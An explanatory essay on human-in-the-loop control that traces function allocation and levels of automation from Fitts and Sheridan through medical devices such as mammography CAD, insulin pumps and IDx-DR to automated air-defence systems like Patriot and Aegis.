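# Human-in-the-loop control in healthcare, autonomous weapons and robotics, and when fixed roles stop working

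## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

In human-in-the-loop control, an automated system cannot complete a given action until a person performs or approves a step. Hospitals, armed forces and robot makers all use some form of it. It belongs to an older and wider subject, the division of work between people and machines, which psychologists and engineers have studied systematically since about 1950. Much of that research was based on the assumption that a designer could assign tasks to people and machines before a system went into use, and then leave those assignments fixed. That assumption is harder to maintain as AI becomes more capable.

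Suppose someone tells an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, to clear old files out of a shared folder. The agent sorts the files by date, then pauses and shows a command that would delete forty of them. The person is in the loop because the agent deletes nothing until they allow it. If the agent instead deletes the files without waiting for approval, while the person watches and can stop or override it, the person is on the loop. If the agent does the job at night with nobody there to intervene, the person is out of the loop.

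In the version with the two buttons, users tend to click through prompt after prompt so that the agent can carry on, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this problem, which is called "approval fatigue". A system can still meet the definition of "in the loop" when the person doesn't read the command, because the definition only specifies where the machine has to wait.

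Which of the three labels fits a machine depends on which action one has in mind. An essay in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a pre-set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept course. The pilot is out of the loop if it covers only the steering, but in the loop if it also covers the decision to release. The essay complains that many people who promise a human in the loop never say which loop they mean. It also argues that the phrase implies the wrong order, in which the machine's task is taken as given and a place for the human is found afterward.

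### Dividing the work by comparing abilities

The research tradition began by comparing people and machines. Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to each, and its founding text is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report, and a group of ten psychologists wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of air traffic control. The pressing problem was crowding near airports, where all the traffic had to use the same runway and delays could occasionally reach several hours.

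Before recommending research on displays or radio procedure, the group had to guess what part a human controller would play in the future system. They set out four possibilities. The system might be fully automatic, or automatic with people monitoring it. People might routinely perform a few critical functions while semi-automatic machinery did the rest. Or they might stay in charge, much as in 1951, with better computers and displays to help them.

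To choose among these, Fitts and colleagues drew up a list of eleven statements, six on what humans do better than "present-day machines" and five on the reverse. They listed detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment as human strengths, and quick and forceful responses, repetitive work, computation and doing many things at once as machine strengths. They gave evidence for the entries where they had it. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. A car owner can recognise the car under dust, in poor light and from an odd angle, which no instrument of the time could match. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took 1.55 seconds on average just to begin levelling the aircraft after being shown their instrument panel, much longer than an automatic pilot would have taken to respond.

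They also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they put the words "present-day" above both halves of the list for the same reason. The comparison could justify an allocation only for as long as it held, and they did not claim to know how long that would be. They thought ability should be weighed alongside cost, training, and the chance that a pilot who relied on the autopilot would lose the skill of flying by hand.

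Later readers of the Fitts list often dropped its hedges. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) describe the literal reading, which is to automate whatever the machine does better and give the person the rest. They cite a 1997 review that found, based on practitioners' opinions, that the list or a variant of it was still the most widely used technique in the field. Among its many critics, William Rouse asked why a task should belong to only one performer when either could do it acceptably. His question led to dynamic allocation, in which tasks are assigned during operation. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected function allocation entirely. They argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare.

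de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough scientific theory. In their view it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that machines take over a function once they surpass people at it. That seems a fair defence, but it comes at a price. A theory that explains past decisions to automate gives little help to a designer who has to assign a task today and expects the machine's column to keep growing.

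### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The 1951 list assigns each ability to either people or machines. By the 1970s a computer could carry out a short sequence of movements and check the results as it went, which made possible an arrangement the list did not describe. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the control actions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) developed the idea for undersea vehicles with mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such varied work alone, so the promising approach was to combine human and computer control.

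A system that T. L. Brooks was then building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates this. The operator could control the robot arm directly, by moving a master arm that it copied, or could record positions and combine commands into a routine. In a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, the arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle, pulled, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant that the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator started the routine with one button and could take back control at any moment by tugging the control stick. The operator decided that the nut should come off, showed the machine how to remove it, and then watched it work.

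An overview from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Watching a screen is only part of this work. Supervisors exert much of their influence through planning and programming, before the machine moves.

The 1978 study is also the source of the best-known scale in the field. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Their scale has ten levels, running from full human control to full machine control. In the wording that later became standard, five of them go roughly like this:

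- Level 1: the computer offers no assistance, and the person does everything.
- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
- Level 10: the computer decides and acts by itself and ignores the person.

The file-deleting agent with its two buttons is at level 5. It would be at level 6 if the same screen also had a thirty-second countdown and the agent deleted the files when it ended.

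As intended, the scale gave people words for the middle ground between human control and full automation. An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, for example, treats the long debate over whether pilots and controllers should "stay in the loop" as a debate about which level to choose. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to choose, though according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction* the original work was never intended to give any. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) has a deeper objection, which is that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He thinks a designer can aim for a high degree of both, so he measures them on two separate axes. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, and this gives the photographer more say over the picture.

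### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number for a system's level of automation also hides the fact that the system can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* by dividing a system's work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

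For example, two airliners might be on converging paths in busy airspace. Radar and onboard transmitters gather their positions and altitudes without effort from the controller, so acquiring information is almost wholly automatic. A computer projects both paths forward and warns that the aircraft will pass too close in six minutes, which automates most of the analysis. The computer might then list several changes of heading or altitude, or recommend one, and the controller picks, which puts the decision somewhere between level 2 and level 4. The controller then reads the instruction to one of the pilots over the radio, so acting is still at level 1.

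In a second version, the last two steps change. The computer proposes a single new heading and transmits it to the aircraft once the controller presses a key. A human is in the loop in both versions, but the controller in the second has much less to do and much less reason to think about the traffic. If the computer's analysis misses a conflict, the controller gets no proposal to approve. A person who approves decisions can't catch a mistake the machine made in an earlier step unless they also watch the raw data.

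### What the person is there for

Levels describe how much authority a person has, but not why anyone wanted a person there, and the reasons differ. Mitchell and colleagues trace the role of an AI agent's user to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning, the person's responses are used for training. The Fitts list gives an older reason, that the person does part of the job better.

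The oldest reason for keeping a human in the loop is that the person is better at the task than the machine. It is also the most fragile reason, because it no longer applies once the machine catches up.

A person whose role is to catch errors can be worse than the machine on average and still be useful, provided that the two make different mistakes and the person has the time and information to notice the machine's. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between someone who forms a judgment independently of the system and someone who forms it through the system. A judge who reads a computer's estimate of reoffending risk can still weigh it against the case file. But a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them into the field of view is much less able to notice when the software has drawn them wrongly.

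Authorisation does not depend on ability in the same way. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A more accurate computer would not obviously weaken the case for that commitment, because part of its point is that a human should make such a decision and answer for it.

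Computer scientists also use "human in the loop" for people who label training data. In active learning, a program repeatedly sends a person the examples it is least certain about, and the person labels them. Baum and Laux compare this annotator with a manager who can override a computer's hiring recommendation. Unlike the manager, the annotator makes no decisions about applicants and may never learn what the labels are for.

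One click can serve several of these purposes at once, some better than others. A person who approves the deletion of forty files is checking for mistakes and giving permission, and the click may also be used to train the next model. If that person has stopped reading the prompts, they still formally give permission, but the click does very little to catch errors and may do harm as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight enters the training of later systems and reinforces itself.

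### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux think that describing a person as "in" or "on" a loop obscures more than it reveals, and replace it with a causal test. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an outcome without the person's contribution. It is corrective if the process produces outcomes by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Imagining that the person falls asleep helps distinguish the two, because the process would stop with a gate but continue with a switch.

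On the ten-level scale, the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, which it does not do between levels 4 and 5. On the file-deletion screen, an inattentive user only delays the work at level 5 but loses the files at level 6, where the system deletes them at the end of a countdown unless the user intervenes.

The test applies to one decision at a time, so a driver can hold several roles on the same journey. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to step in, so the driver is out of the loop. The driver may still have some influence if the car lets them adjust in advance how readily the brakes engage. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and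 count it as a form of being on the loop, alongside watching in real time and reviewing the records afterwards.

That last move stretches the term a long way, since it puts people on the loop who are absent when the machine acts. Baum and Laux limit it by requiring that the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the settings. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. They also acknowledge that their categories depend on how one defines the decision, so the missile example is still ambiguous, but the test forces a speaker to name the decision before using the label.

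Neither position guarantees oversight. A person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is a gate but not an overseer. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone with the preparation and opportunity to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate, and they see this contrast in European law. The EU's data-protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", a rule that a token human presence can seem to satisfy. The AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which is harder to fake with a token presence.

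The two roles are also in tension when one person holds both. Someone whose action keeps a process running is part of that process, which makes it hard to also be an outside critic of it. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to make disagreements visible. The person clearing out the shared folder has neither safeguard. They want the job finished, it cannot proceed without their click, and nobody else is looking at the list.

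## How has medicine divided work between clinicians and machines?

Medicine has tried most of the ways to divide work between people and machines. Some software only advises a doctor, and some checks an X-ray after a radiologist has read it. Insulin pumps adjust their own doses through the night, and one eye-screening system gives a result without a doctor reviewing it first. The table orders these arrangements by how much the machine does on its own. The last column gives the usual position in the United States, where the main examples come from.

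| Arrangement | Who acts | Who checks | Who can stop it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The clinician | The clinician, by reviewing the basis of the advice | The clinician, by ignoring the advice | Mainly the clinician |
| Second reader | The radiologist | The software marks possible misses, and the radiologist judges the marks | The radiologist | Mainly the radiologist |
| Closed-loop treatment | The machine, within limits | The patient or the clinical team | The patient or the clinical team | Unclear, and split between the maker and the people who run it |
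| Autonomous diagnosis | The machine | An eye specialist, but only after a positive result | A clinician, by ordering an eye examination anyway | For IDx-DR, the maker |

Surgical robots are not in the table because a surgeon steers most of them throughout, which makes them a case of remote operation.

### Advice the doctor can check

Suppose a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, to a patient whose last blood test showed low potassium, which makes the drug more dangerous. A type of software called clinical decision support shows a warning on the screen. The doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the warning, and the software can do nothing further. In a malpractice case, a court will mostly ask whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

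The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In December 2016 Congress took some decision support out of that category. The current guide to the exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January 2026. It isn't binding, but it tells makers how the agency reads the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

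- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and its maker does not intend it to replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

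The last condition makes a human check part of the legal definition. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and by describing the data behind it so that doctors can judge whether the data are representative of their patients. In one FDA example, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines. It shows the doctor which criteria the patient met and whether any expected information was missing.

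A doctor also needs time to do the review. The FDA therefore keeps software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under device rules. One reason it cites is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of a warning when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. The agency thinks time pressure makes this bias worse. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the agency would still oversee it.

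The test depends on what the maker intends and provides, so the software's legal status stays the same even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation.

The previous version of the guidance, from 2022, was stricter. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, lists three features, any of which would make software fail the third condition: a risk score for a disease, a time-critical recommendation, or a single recommended option instead of several. Ruling out single recommendations put the boundary just below level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at which the computer suggests one course of action. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the statute contained no such limits.

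The FDA partly relaxed its position in January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The agency still considers that a program giving a single recommendation fails the condition, but it does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that recommends one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use can now qualify for this leniency.

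One reasonable argument for the change is that when only one treatment makes sense, a rule that favours lists could push makers to add options that nobody should choose. But a doctor can agree with a single answer without doing the thinking that choosing from a list requires. The maker also has to decide, at least initially, that only one option is appropriate, which is part of the judgment the doctor was supposed to check.

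### A second look at the mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an early attempt to have a machine catch a doctor's mistakes. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and the software then marks areas that might be cancer. The radiologist looks again and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The software cannot call anyone back, so the radiologist is in the loop for every decision.

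The FDA approved the technology for mammography in 1998, and tests on selected images looked promising. In one test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of them, the woman had screened negative but was found to have cancer before her next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of their readings of these 31 cases without the software and in 42.1% with it. With the software, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

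US clinics adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008, they used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period, so researchers could compare their results before and after. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the difference could easily have been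 chance. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. Across all the facilities, readings with CAD scored 0.871 on a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and readings without it scored 0.919.

A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found much less harm and still no benefit. At the centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

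*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether these earlier results could be explained by radiologists' inexperience with computer-aided detection (CAD) and the use of film for many images. It analyzed 625,625 digital examinations from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

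The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup result, and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult cases. Still, the result suggests that a second look can sometimes make detection worse.

One explanation is the number of false marks. In the most optimistic estimate, according to Lehman and colleagues, CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Among 1,000 women, that would mean finding about one extra cancer, and the radiologist would have to pick out its mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Radiologists who dismiss that many marks may get into the habit of dismissing them.

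Radiologists may also have relied too much on the absence of a CAD mark. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. The software was also best at finding specks of calcium, which are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may grow slowly. Radiologists using CAD found more of these cancers (1.2 per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it) but no more invasive cancers.

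Other studies were more favourable to computer-aided detection (CAD). In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) concluded from a randomised trial that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two human readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, the American radiologist Matthew Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. He argued that most practices could not afford two readers.

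A randomised trial is better evidence than a comparison of clinics that chose whether to buy the software. But Gilbert and colleagues mainly tested whether CAD could replace a second reader, while most American clinics gave it to a radiologist working alone. Gromet's result, however, does conflict with the larger studies. CAD might have been a fair substitute for a second reader under trial conditions, but the largest records of everyday practice did not show the gains used to justify its cost, which Lehman and colleagues estimated at more than $400 million a year. Newer AI for breast screening has done considerably better in trials.

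### Machines that give the treatment

The "loop" in "closed-loop treatment" refers to feedback, not to a person's involvement. Engineers call a control system closed-loop when it measures the result of its own action and adjusts the next action accordingly. An insulin pump is closed-loop if a glucose reading changes the dose without a person intervening.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a low, continuous supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses for meals. In September 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, the first device in the United States to monitor glucose and supply basal insulin automatically. It was a hybrid, which means that it automated only part of the job. It works like this:

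1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes.
2. An algorithm compares the readings with a target and works out how much basal insulin the patient needs.
3. The pump raises, lowers or withholds the basal dose without asking.
4. Before a meal, the patient estimates the carbohydrates and enters the number. The pump calculates a dose, and the patient requests it.

A patient who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate needs six units for a 60-gram meal. If the patient enters 30 grams by mistake, the system gives only three, and the automatic part has to make up the difference later. It can't do this very well, because insulin under the skin takes effect more slowly than a meal raises blood glucose, and the best time for the dose has passed by the time the sensor detects the rise. The designers therefore left meal entry to the patient, who knows in advance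 when a meal is coming.

Baum and Laux's test is to imagine that the person falls asleep, which the patient here does every night. The pump carries on, so the patient is on the loop for basal insulin and can stop the pump when awake. For meals, the patient is in the loop, because the pump gives no meal dose until someone requests it. The patient also changes the sensor and tubing, responds to alarms, and takes over when the automatic mode cannot run. According to Potts, in *FDA Approves Artificial Pancreas*, the risks include glucose that is too low or too high, and the FDA required a further study of the device's performance in everyday use.

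Ten years later, this division is still mostly in place. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) describes how users announce meals, exercise and even sleep. The research charity Breakthrough T1D has led a new consensus on what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the consensus does not prescribe a particular technology and acknowledges that some patients may want to keep dosing for meals themselves.

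A newer algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, may make those announcements, the patient's most demanding task, optional. In its first human trial, 24 adults went through three consecutive three-week phases, beginning with full meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports early signs that the algorithm can keep glucose on target without announcements. The trial was small and short, so larger ones would need to confirm the result.

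Sedasys, a sedation machine, was in use for a shorter time. Johnson & Johnson built it to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. In the United States an anaesthesia specialist usually does this. With Sedasys, a doctor and nurse without that specialty chose the dose, and the machine tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart and blood pressure. It also played a request through an earpiece for the patient to squeeze a vibrating handset, since a patient who doesn't respond may be too deeply sedated. The machine reduced or stopped the drug by itself at signs of trouble, but only the team could decide that a patient needed more.

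The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010, then approved it in 2013 only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales. Anaesthesiologists had campaigned against it, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than the approval allowed. Having to keep a specialist nearby also reduced how much a hospital could save by using the machine. Poor clinical results do not seem to have been the reason for the weak sales. In the company's trial of about 1,000 patients, blood oxygen fell less in those on Sedasys than in those on the usual sedatives.

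When a closed-loop machine harms a patient, it may be hard to find a negligent decision by any clinician. The patient could sue the maker, but US law limits this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Both the 670G and Sedasys received this approval. Claims that the maker broke FDA requirements can still go ahead. Patients who run their own pumps therefore carry more of the risk than they might expect with an "automatic" device.

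### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can lead to blindness. Regular examinations catch it early, but many patients miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both of the patient's eyes, and the software checks whether the images are good enough. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should be screened again in 12 months. The software doesn't recommend a treatment or look for other eye diseases.

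The main trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received a few hours of training. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them. The researchers had set targets in advance of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyse, the system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

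At those rates, about 13 of every 100 patients with the condition would get a negative result, and about nine of every 100 without it would be referred unnecessarily. Under the referral rule, a specialist examines everyone with a positive result and can correct the false alarms, but nobody looks at the negatives until the next screening. This is acceptable largely because retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a year's delay does limited harm in most cases, but the same rule would work poorly for a disease that progresses within weeks.

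The maker also accepted liability for the system's diagnostic performance when clinics use it as the label directs, and took out malpractice insurance. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, argued that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image should not be liable for the system's reading. This seems right. Radiologists using CAD did not have this problem, because they could always judge the image themselves. It is not clear that the maker's commitment would help a patient whose clinic failed to follow up on a referral.

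IDx could make such a promise because its system has a narrowly defined use and error rates measured in a trial, so an insurer can price the risk. The system uses a specified camera to look for one disease in adults who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with that disease.

### Where language models fit

Doctors now use general-purpose language models to look up treatments, draft notes and think through difficult cases, and patients use the same models to ask about symptoms and test results. One model can fill several of the roles in the table in a single conversation.

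Suppose a doctor pastes a radiologist's written report into a chatbot and asks for follow-up options. This closely resembles the FDA's examples of exempt advice. If the doctor then uploads the scan and asks whether the radiologist missed anything, the model becomes a second reader, and the exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image for diagnosis. The exemption also does not apply if the patient pastes in the same report at home and asks what to do, because the FDA treats software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. If a clinic connects the model to its ordering system, the model can also take actions, as in recent pilots of AI that renews prescriptions.

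The model is the same in each case, so it is hard to classify under a rule that sorts products. US device law also depends on what the maker intends a product to be used for. A company that does not offer its chatbot for diagnosis may stay outside the device rules even if many people use it to diagnose themselves or others.

Independent review is difficult too. A doctor can check a program that matches patients to a guideline by reading the guideline. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The doctor also cannot easily judge whether the training data resemble their own patients, because the data include a large part of the internet. Looking up the sources the model cites is a real check, but it takes time, which the doctor was probably trying to save by using the model.

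The FDA has begun to look for another approach. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, it acknowledged that these devices may carry "unique risks" compared with older software (FDA, 2026). HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) gives some of the reasons: users can make open-ended requests, one system can perform many tasks, and similar questions can get different answers.

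The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk along two axes. The first is how independently a function acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this as a scale from information that does not direct the user, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Together they form a level-of-automation scale with consequences added, applied to each function separately, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. This approach is more useful for a product with four functions than for a chatbot, because somebody has to list the functions before scoring them, and a chatbot's users keep finding new ones.

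A second proposal is to evaluate these systems by competency, which is closer to how medicine judges people. Examiners test a new doctor on a sample of tasks and trust that someone who passes can handle the rest. But they know from long experience what a person who passes can usually do, and they have no such experience with models that change every few months. The proposal also raises a legal question, because states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are concerned about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

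None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that its 26 questions also cover AI agents. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his view that such models should neither count as commercial devices nor go unregulated.

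A patient using a chatbot alone is the arrangement least like the older ones. A patient with an insulin pump supervises a machine that its maker designed and tested for one job. A positive IDx-DR result sends the patient to a specialist. Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until Monday has to check the answer, act on it and decide when to stop trusting it, usually without the training to do so. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need tighter controls than those for clinicians, because people with little medical knowledge are less likely to recognise an error.

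## How have armed forces divided work between operators and weapons?

Since about 1980, some warships and air defence batteries have been able to pick a target and fire at it without a person's approval. Their designers allowed this mainly because a person would often be too slow. A ship's crew may have only seconds before a missile hits, whereas a patient usually has some time to notice and correct an insulin pump's mistake.

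### Defensive weapons that can fire by themselves

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, lists several long-serving systems that can select and attack targets under set conditions, including Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot.

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, used as a ship's last defence against an incoming missile. In manual mode, the radar tracks the threat and the computer works out where to aim, but a sailor must press a button to fire. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything whose speed and course match its criteria. The sailor decides when to turn this mode on and can make the gun hold fire.

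The automatic mode exists because crews have little time to react. By rough calculation, a missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second comes over a ship's horizon about 28 kilometres away, leaving around 90 seconds between the first possible radar contact and impact. Phalanx is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. If three or four missiles arrive together, a sailor who has to approve each burst may not have time to approve the second.

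Aegis, which links the radar and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, reaches much further and gives the crew more to decide. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules, called doctrine statements, that define a threat by features such as speed, altitude and heading. In most modes, a person still orders each launch. In the most automated mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits an active rule unless someone stops it. The crew therefore exercises much of its judgment when writing the rules, before any aircraft appears, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

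Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes them in an article for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps to identify and rank threats, and the operator is in the loop because they order the launch. In automatic mode, the system attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The operator is then on the loop, and can interrupt an attack but doesn't have to approve it.

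Requiring a person to make the decision to fire doesn't prevent every mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes chose to fire on an aircraft that turned out to be an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, but the ship's own data later showed that it had been climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes this and two other military accidents partly to the way the armed forces buy and develop software.

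### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One of those other cases is Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq. American commanders expected heavy missile attacks, perhaps with chemical warheads. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another. According to MIT Technology Review, the United States deployed 40 Patriot batteries, set to a high degree of automation, and its allies contributed another 22.

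On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry later reconstructed what happened:

1. The Tornado's identification transponder, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, was probably not working.
2. A Patriot battery picked up the aircraft as it descended. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have.
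3. The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer. Much of its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little information from elsewhere.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed that the missile was coming for them, and they fired.

Both airmen died. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

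A few days later, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed its radar in response, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* recounts. On 2 April the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's account, the battery had kept its launchers on standby. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

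American Patriot units attacked eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were allied aircraft.

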